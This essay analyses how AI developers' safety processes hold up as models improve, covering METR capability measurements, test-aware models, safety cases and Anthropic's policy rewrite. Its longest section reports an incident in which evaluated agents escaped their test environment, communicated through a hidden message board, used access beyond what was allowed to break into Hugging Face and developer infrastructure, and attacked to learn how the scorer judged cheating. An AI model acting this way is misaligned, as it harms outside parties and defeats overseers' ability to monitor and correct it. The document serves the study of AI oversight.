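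A more basic problem is that both calculations assume the releases are alike. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They could not say, for example, whether building a system that lands a plane automatically is like building one that passes the pilot's commands to the wings electronically. They thought the assumption would probably fail, which would make even their modest formula too optimistic.

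The assumption gets worse as models become more capable. Suppose the chance of a miss starts at 1 per cent but rises by a twentieth of its value with each release, because models improve faster than the tests. By the fiftieth release it is about 11 per cent, and the probability that all fifty are clean is 12 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if the chance of a miss had stayed at 1 per cent. Yet the worsening process still has a 72 per cent chance of getting through its first twenty releases cleanly, against 82 per cent for the constant one. Twenty clean releases would therefore give a manager little evidence of which process the company had.

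### How fast the tests wear out

That rise of a twentieth is invented, and nobody has measured how quickly the error rate of a real safety process grows. But METR has measured how quickly models outgrow its tests. It uses a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

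With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If OpenAI leaves a year between reviews of its framework, horizons could go from three hours to thirty between reviews. In the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports, they would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. Both companies also test models between these dates, but they may be using tests and thresholds chosen for much weaker systems.

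When a test becomes too easy for a model, the result is often very imprecise, though not necessarily wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how METR, where she works, measured Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, but because it could do nearly all of METR's tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

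Testers can write longer tasks, but they also need people to do them to find out how long they take. In January METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work, and each doubling of the horizon roughly doubles the hours needed.

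METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes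 to 5 hours.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the whole trend gives a misleading picture of practical ability. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs on their own staff's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a developer that relies on benchmarks may be overestimating its models, which is safer than underestimating them.

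This is only partly reassuring. AI does best on tasks that clearly succeed or fail, such as breaking into a computer. Real research is messier, and its success often can't be judged right away. Benchmarks may therefore be a better guide to the danger from hacking than to AI's usefulness in a laboratory. It is also hard to set a sensible threshold for an ability when two ways of measuring it give results that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

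### Models that recognise a test

Test results predict later behaviour only if the tests resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini made this a condition of any forecast from test data. Engineers meet it for ordinary software by choosing realistic inputs, but that may not be enough for AI models, which can recognise a test and behave differently in it. If a model does this, ten thousand clean trials show how it behaves during tests, and another ten thousand of the same kind would add very little evidence about how it will behave in use.

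A model that can tell it is being tested may underperform on a test of dangerous skills, or follow the rules more carefully than it would elsewhere. It could do either without a hostile plan, because training could have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests. More capable models are likely to be better at recognising tests, so a developer can't assume that this year's model will miss the signs that last year's missed.

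Testers can look for evidence of this. When METR assessed GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. METR added that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly improved. The method also works only if the written reasoning is a fair guide to why the model acts as it does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to report how their in-house models score on tests of whether a model can detect when it is being evaluated and whether its written reasoning is faithful.

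Developers can also make tests more like real use, but this carries risks. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Monitoring the model after release gives the most realistic evidence, but by then the process is detecting harm to users that it was meant to prevent.

### AI that carries out the safety process

Twenty releases ago, people did nearly all the work in a typical safety process, but AI now does a growing share. Charnock and colleagues list evaluations, safety research and the production of training data among the sensitive tasks that developers give to models in-house. Developers may therefore judge the next model using a different process from the one that produced the good record, even if the published framework is unchanged.

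Using AI affects how much time the process has. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, which suited AI well because a script's speed is easy to measure.

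METR also studied how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz's 2026 commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

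This is uncomfortably close to one of Anthropic's own thresholds, which a model meets if AI has doubled the rate of progress. If the rate has doubled but AI accounts for only most of the increase, Anthropic is just below the threshold. The top of METR's range would put it well above, and the bottom well below. The comparison is rough, because METR and Anthropic may not define normal progress in the same way. Even so, it suggests that a numerical threshold can fail to give a clear answer just when a developer needs one. Readers can't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

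AI doesn't yet speed up every part of the work equally. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can check whether a model has improved at mathematics, but they can't check in the same way whether a test would catch an unfamiliar danger. If this difference lasts, developers will build models faster while the supply of good tests still depends on a small number of skilled people. The difference may be shrinking, though. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

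Even if AI becomes good at this work, developers will need reasons to trust it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or compromised model could distort the safety research. A developer that uses one model to test the next relies on the older model's honesty. Habli and Kelly's warning applies here too, because a fault in the older model can spoil the evidence about the newer one.

A second AI system could check the first, but the pair would miss more dangers than you would expect from multiplying their error rates. If each missed one danger in a hundred and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program in the hope that the versions would fail at different moments. Using several versions helped, but much less than it would have if the failures had been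 independent, because some problems are hard for everyone and different teams make similar errors. Two AI models from one company may have learned from much the same data, so they could easily have more in common than two teams of programmers.

Human inspection still finds problems that automated systems miss. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They propose that developers disclose how long their models work without human steering and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Outsiders could use these figures to see how much of the old process people still carry out, but not how carefully they do it.

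### Margins and forecasts

Engineers in other fields guard against the unexpected by building in a margin. Rushby notes that an aircraft wing has to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect. The method works because engineers know what kind of stress breaks a wing and can predict how the wing responds as the stress grows. But software, as Rushby points out, is "nothing but design". It fails when a particular combination of events triggers a mistake in the design, so a program that copes with heavy traffic may still fail on one odd input.

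AI models are a little more like wings than ordinary programs are, because their general performance improves along a fairly steady trend, and a developer can say how far a model is from a threshold on that trend. But at the pace METR measured, a 1.5-fold margin on the time horizon would last about two months, and a sixfold margin a little over nine. The margin also has to cover measurement error. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, and an error that large would have used up nearly all of a sixfold margin before the next model made any progress. Anthropic ran into similar trouble with its abandoned sixfold margin, which applied to the scale of its models rather than their time horizons.

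A developer could use forecasts to decide when to prepare. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Applying that rate to the one-hour horizon of March 2025 gives about 7 hours by November 2026, but public models reached up to 27 hours. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but a safety team that had planned for 7-hour models would have been badly behind.

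Cotra did better by allowing for the chance that the trend had sped up. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance of more than 15 hours and an 80 per cent chance of less than 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median. So a good forecaster came to seriously doubt a sound estimate within two months, largely because the measurements were so noisy.

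Forecasts like hers are good enough to help a developer decide when to start building harder tests and stronger safeguards, especially if it plans for the fast end of the range. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe, because a time horizon is an average over many tasks, and a model can acquire one dangerous skill well before or after its average suggests.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

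The National Research Council's committee recommended relying on a "dependability case", a close relative of the safety case, instead of trusting a process. The developer states exactly what it claims about the system, lists the assumptions behind the claim and presents the evidence. The committee considers software "guilty until proven innocent", so the developer carries the burden of proof, though it is free to choose its methods.

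A developer might claim that an amateur could not use its AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. It may at first argue that the model lacks the skill, and offer test results as evidence. This requires assuming that the testers drew out everything the model could do. If the next model shows the skill in tests, or recognises that it is being tested, the developer needs a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards would stop the amateur. To support that, it needs new evidence, such as the results of determined attempts to get past the safeguards, and has to assume that real attackers are no more skilled than the people who made those attempts. A clean record with earlier models would not replace this evidence, because the claim is about the new model.

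The committee's strict rule for updates is that "a modified system is a new system". Whenever a system or its surroundings change, developers should re-examine the evidence and replace whatever is no longer convincing. The guidance software in the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, the assumptions about its operating conditions no longer held and the system failed catastrophically.

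The committee imagined a factory protection system that must fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and assumed that it would face at most ten demands a year. At that rate it would fail about once a century. If it turns out to face a thousand demands a year, it will fail about once a year, although the system itself has not got worse. The committee would have the operators take it out of service, or protect the plant in some other way, until someone has re-examined the case. An AI safeguard that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 raises the same issue if a cheaper or more popular model brings a hundred times as many attacks.

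Few AI developers have promised anything so firm. Google DeepMind leaves updates to its own discretion, and OpenAI's rule on documentation before training runs was still a proposal in September 2026. An update rule would have to list in advance the findings that invalidate a case, such as a model solving nearly all of a test or a monitor missing a planted violation. Without that list, the developer decides whether its own argument still holds while under pressure to launch.

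Safety cases have weaknesses too. The developer usually writes the case, and a clever author can make weak evidence look strong. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, observed that some people draw confidence from building such a case while ignoring the experience collected in standards, and thought it more sensible to use both. Littlewood and Strigini found that when a product from a successful process also passes a long test, confidence rises, but not dramatically, because each piece of evidence was weak to begin with. Time is also short, because if a team needs three months to write and review a case, the time horizon of the best models will have grown by a factor of about 1.8 by the end.

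Littlewood and Strigini's own answer was to demand less of the software. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers said. Plant designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. An AI developer could likewise cap the reliability it assumes for any one safeguard, cut a model off from systems it doesn't need, and put simple, independent controls between the model and anything dangerous. These measures depend less on knowing exactly what the model can do, so they should become outdated more slowly than a test does.

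They also make the model less useful, and a developer racing its competitors has reasons not to accept that. The National Research Council's committee expected that some customers wouldn't accept it either. It wrote that if nobody could agree on an acceptable reduction in what a system does, the system might be impossible to build with the technology of the day.

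## How OpenAI's process missed the warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online library where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment, worked together without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. The test was part of OpenAI's safety process, meant to find out how well unreleased models could hack so that the company could decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May.

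A process protects people only if staff carry out its steps and those steps cover the places where danger arises. OpenAI's process fell short in both respects.

### From the first sighting to disclosure

For much of this work, OpenAI had given its agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. But in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

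On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and worked out that the agents were using a message board. But on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and knocked it offline. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service, and closed the routes they knew about. The response leaders did not know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had identified it eight days earlier.

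Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had not noticed it, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's security staff found out what the agents had been doing only after another alert on 19 July. They connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the day after. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but OpenAI left out the sightings in May and June.

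The warnings became public on 26 August, when OpenAI published two accounts with slightly different verdicts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have".

### Where the process did not reach

OpenAI's customers use its models with several protections, including instructions to stay within bounds, filters that block dangerous requests, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI did not apply these to the evaluation. It had a good reason to switch off the filters, because a model that refuses to hack will score low however skilled it is, but that reason did not apply to the other protections. When OpenAI later tested its models with the standard customer set-up, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure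 fell by a factor of more than 100.

That result makes the instructions the agents received in July important. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not released them. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone.

The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misconduct. They covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't make a model refuse anything, so OpenAI could have used one and still measured the models' full hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief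 scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. But OpenAI was running the evaluation to find that out, so it decided how closely to monitor the test based on a guess about the result.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the missing monitors mattered, but it probably overstates how well monitors will work next time. OpenAI's researchers had used hindsight from the incident to make their monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The estimate also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert. In June, the responders received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the run continue.

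Unclear escalation rules help explain why OpenAI missed the warnings. According to OpenAI's analysis, the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. On 5 July staff found the security holes and closed them, as they might after any break-in. But OpenAI's own models had broken in, and the company was about to run them again. A specialist in model behaviour might have seen at once that models which had learned to communicate in secret would look for another way to do it. OpenAI's rules did not make clear which specialists had to be involved, who could stop a run, or who had to approve a restart.

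The response was slow even when detection succeeded on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the evaluations at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

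It is less clear whether OpenAI also broke its published safety framework, which requires extra safeguards for a model with Critical hacking ability even during development. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) in July that on a plain reading the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this, and the first model it designated as Critical was Astra, in September. The definition of Critical refers to attacks on many well-defended critical systems, while the hundreds of agents working together in July had mainly attacked one company. A single model's score may not predict well what many copies of it can do together, and the definition doesn't specify how to count them.

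### What the outside investigators could examine

Nearly all of this account of OpenAI's internal failures comes from OpenAI. The company invited outsiders to investigate, but mainly to study the agents.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

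The investigators also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. OpenAI had announced in July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. A developer that accepted the first explanation might have hidden its answer keys, which would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

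The investigation could not do the same for OpenAI's management. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out the earlier incidents during training, the company's own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore did not examine why the May sighting went no further, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's reports, which they had not seen before publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

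Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But even honest investigators will find this pressure hard to ignore if they depend on a company's goodwill for their next invitation.

The week after OpenAI disclosed its role, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead or at least review these investigations, The Decoder reports. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so facts about its management may also emerge through state investigators and the courts.

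### Other developers had similar incidents

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times, says that Google has reported something similar and that the companies did not know about the hacking at the time.

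These cases make it harder to blame the incident on OpenAI's culture alone. Four competitors with different managers and safety frameworks all lost track of what their models were doing in tests. The Times counted more than ten worrying incidents at OpenAI, more than at any other company. But companies that monitor more closely and publish more will report more incidents, so the count may not show which company is the most careless.

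### Warnings from staff and pressure to release

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The attack later exposed this gap. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no safeguards in response.

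This makes Pachocki's explanation incomplete. OpenAI may well have underestimated the model, but people inside the company had argued for watching it more closely. The Times saw the emails, which are stronger evidence than recollection alone, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from two unnamed employees. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

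Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved. Altman has the final say under OpenAI's framework, but others apparently made the day-to-day decisions that let the agents out.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who say that staff had raised security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

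In October David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's criticism goes beyond missed alerts, because even staff who followed a trial-and-error process perfectly would still learn about each new danger from an accident.

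Days earlier, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and he describes that communication as his job (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The third, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked.

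NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not published specific reasons for firing the three employees and denies punishing anyone for speaking about safety. Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. But even if OpenAI is right about all three, the firings can weaken a process that depends on staff reporting strange behaviour, because colleagues don't know the reasons either. The three wrote in a joint letter that communications about their firing had left current employees "afraid to speak". An engineer who notices another message board may hesitate to tell METR or anyone else.

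OpenAI has reportedly broken up its preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for doing so: a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and analysts who sit with the engineers know the systems better. But the May warning stalled between teams, so moving the analysts would not have helped unless someone had a duty to pass the warning on and someone else had a duty to respond.

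### Was this a gradual decline?

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, sets out a theory of how organisations drift into accidents. Managers push for lower costs and higher output, while workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of safety. People can't see exactly where the limit is, and each shortcut seems reasonable because the last one did no harm.

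Rasmussen also stressed that when several people's decisions combine to cause an accident, each person may see only a small part of the situation. One of his examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The people who designed the ship, planned its timetable and ran its crew had all made choices that contributed to the disaster, without seeing how those choices would combine.

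This part of the theory fits OpenAI well. The team in May saw the behaviour but not the later compromise. The responders in June knew about the message board, and the leaders in July knew about the compromise but not the board. Each group could make a decision that seemed reasonable given what it knew. If the employees' account is right, the pressure came from the release schedule. Leaving the June run alone also saved time, and it caused no obvious trouble until an internal service failed a week later.

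The idea of decline fits the incident less well. The complaints reported by Reuters suggest that OpenAI's security had been weak for years, and its monitoring had focused on coding agents from the start, so there may have been no stricter practice to decline from. The incident also developed in weeks, whereas this kind of decline usually takes much longer.

A more basic difference is that Rasmussen describes practice moving towards the limit, while at OpenAI the limit was also moving closer. A test environment that was strong enough for last year's models can become unsafe when new models learn to find unknown flaws in it, even if every employee works as before. An AI developer therefore has to tighten its procedures, as well as resist shortcuts, just to stay as safe as it was.

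### The repairs

OpenAI used its two-week training pause to attack and strengthen its own research systems and to extend its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. It also moved staff to security and alignment work and locked away the model that had led the attack.

The new monitoring rules close the gap in coverage, at least as written. Monitors must now run whenever OpenAI gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. For Astra-class models, they must also run whenever the models have tools for any other use. By OpenAI's figures, the monitors need 20 units of computing power for every 100 used for research, so a company with a fixed number of computers would do about 17 per cent less research. Rasmussen's theory predicts that after a year without accidents, managers will look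 for ways to trim overhead like this.

The rule that staff should pause work if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes takes little computing power and may do more to change behaviour. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so the agents could keep running for about an hour before a pause, compared with the five and a half hours between alert and shutdown on 19 July. In June responders confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue, whereas under the new rule they would have to stop it.

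That assumes somebody had graded the June alert as severe. Most security staff would have seen an agent behaving oddly during a hacking test, where odd behaviour is normal. OpenAI promised criteria for grading such alerts and clearer rules about who can stop and restart work, but in August it was still writing them. It was also still building a system to shut down evaluations automatically if the staff on call did not respond. The rules for people were therefore less finished than the technical controls, although the warnings in May and June had failed because of how people handled them.

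By December there was little public evidence of how well the repairs worked. The best evidence was that Astra left the tempting targets alone in OpenAI's tests before release. That result is encouraging about the model, but it doesn't show whether staff would act on an alarm. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

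OpenAI remained cautious after the first pause ended. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. By the end of September, it had paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release a version called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网. These decisions suggest that the company was still willing to accept delays two months after the incident, when public attention was intense. They are weaker evidence of what it will do when public attention fades. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the rules that govern such decisions may change.

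The monitors also have a technical weakness, because they depend largely on a model's reasoning being readable. In September, The Information reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, and the three dismissed employees urged the company in their letter to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models closely. If a new training method makes the reasoning harder to follow, OpenAI could run monitors on every evaluation, as its rules require, and still miss another incident like the message board.

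OpenAI could test how its staff respond to violations by planting a realistic one in an evaluation, without warning those on call, and recording how long they take to stop the run. Neither of its August accounts gives results from such a drill or the number of severe alerts that had led to a pause.

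## Why developers rewrite their own safety rules

OpenAI's staff missed the warnings before the Hugging Face attack while the company's published rules stayed the same. Developers can also change their rules. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the field's best-known promise, to stop training or releasing models if it could not contain their dangers. It did so openly and gave its reasons, and some people who study these policies think the new version is an improvement, so this case is harder to judge than one in which a developer quietly deletes an inconvenient rule.

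### What Anthropic changed

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It repeated the promise in May 2025, in the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ends with a log of earlier, smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, because teams on the shorter schedule had been running tests often instead of improving them. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running on its own; such a model would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it built models at the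 current one.

Two months later Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard against theft that it was about to apply for the first time. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick for getting round the safeguards than through theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month that it had to comply, and an outsider reading the log can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

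Version 3.0 went much further, as the table shows.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Don't train or deploy unless other measures make the risk acceptable | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Write a case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No separate threshold |
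| A model doubles the pace of AI progress | At minimum, have security that would stop state-backed thieves | Such security is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's old and new safety policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. They stress that Anthropic weakened its commitment to build stronger safeguards later but did not lower any it already had in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower level and promises to go higher only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

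For future products, the weakened commitment matters more than the preserved safeguards. It may have begun to matter quickly, since METR's central estimate from October 2026 implies that Anthropic was already close to the threshold in the third row. If a model crossed that threshold, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to have security against state-backed thieves or stop. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to explain the risk in a report and pursue its own safety goals.

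### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky led Anthropic's rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives his own view and not the company's. He argues that Anthropic could not have kept the old promise, and that trying to keep it was already doing harm.

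Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He didn't think such a pause would be good for the world if other companies carried on.

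The harm Karnofsky describes was to Anthropic's own risk assessments. Staff knew that if they declared a model above one of these thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

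This is the best argument for the change, because it means a rule can be so rigid that it works less well. If crossing a threshold would cost a company billions, the people running the tests have a reason not to find that a model has crossed it, so making the process more durable can make its results less valid. But a company can relieve that pressure in two ways: by removing the consequence, as Anthropic did, or by letting someone with nothing at stake decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review valuable but says few organisations are both independent and expert enough to do it, so Anthropic made it mandatory only for the most capable models, and only when the public report is heavily redacted.

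Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one developer would make others take the risks more seriously. He describes a grey zone in which a developer can no longer show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work in the grey zone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money.

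Karnofsky would rather set goals that are ambitious but achievable, because he thinks people accomplish more with them than with goals that are out of reach. His main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes the old policy got departments with other priorities to cooperate on this because staff knew the company had publicly set the goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. In his view, the threat of a pause had little to do with it. If he is right, Anthropic may lose less by dropping the threat than it appears to, though he admits he can't be confident the new goals will work as well.

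### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In the first reply under Karnofsky's essay, a commenter recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The commenter also reports having warned employees that no company could achieve security against state-backed hackers in time, and that Anthropic would change the rule before it had to comply. Most of them, the commenter says, dismissed the warning.

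Anthropic's defence is that it always reserved the right to revise the policy and that earlier versions contained escape clauses. Williams and Freund trace how these clauses broadened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless company being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then also have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

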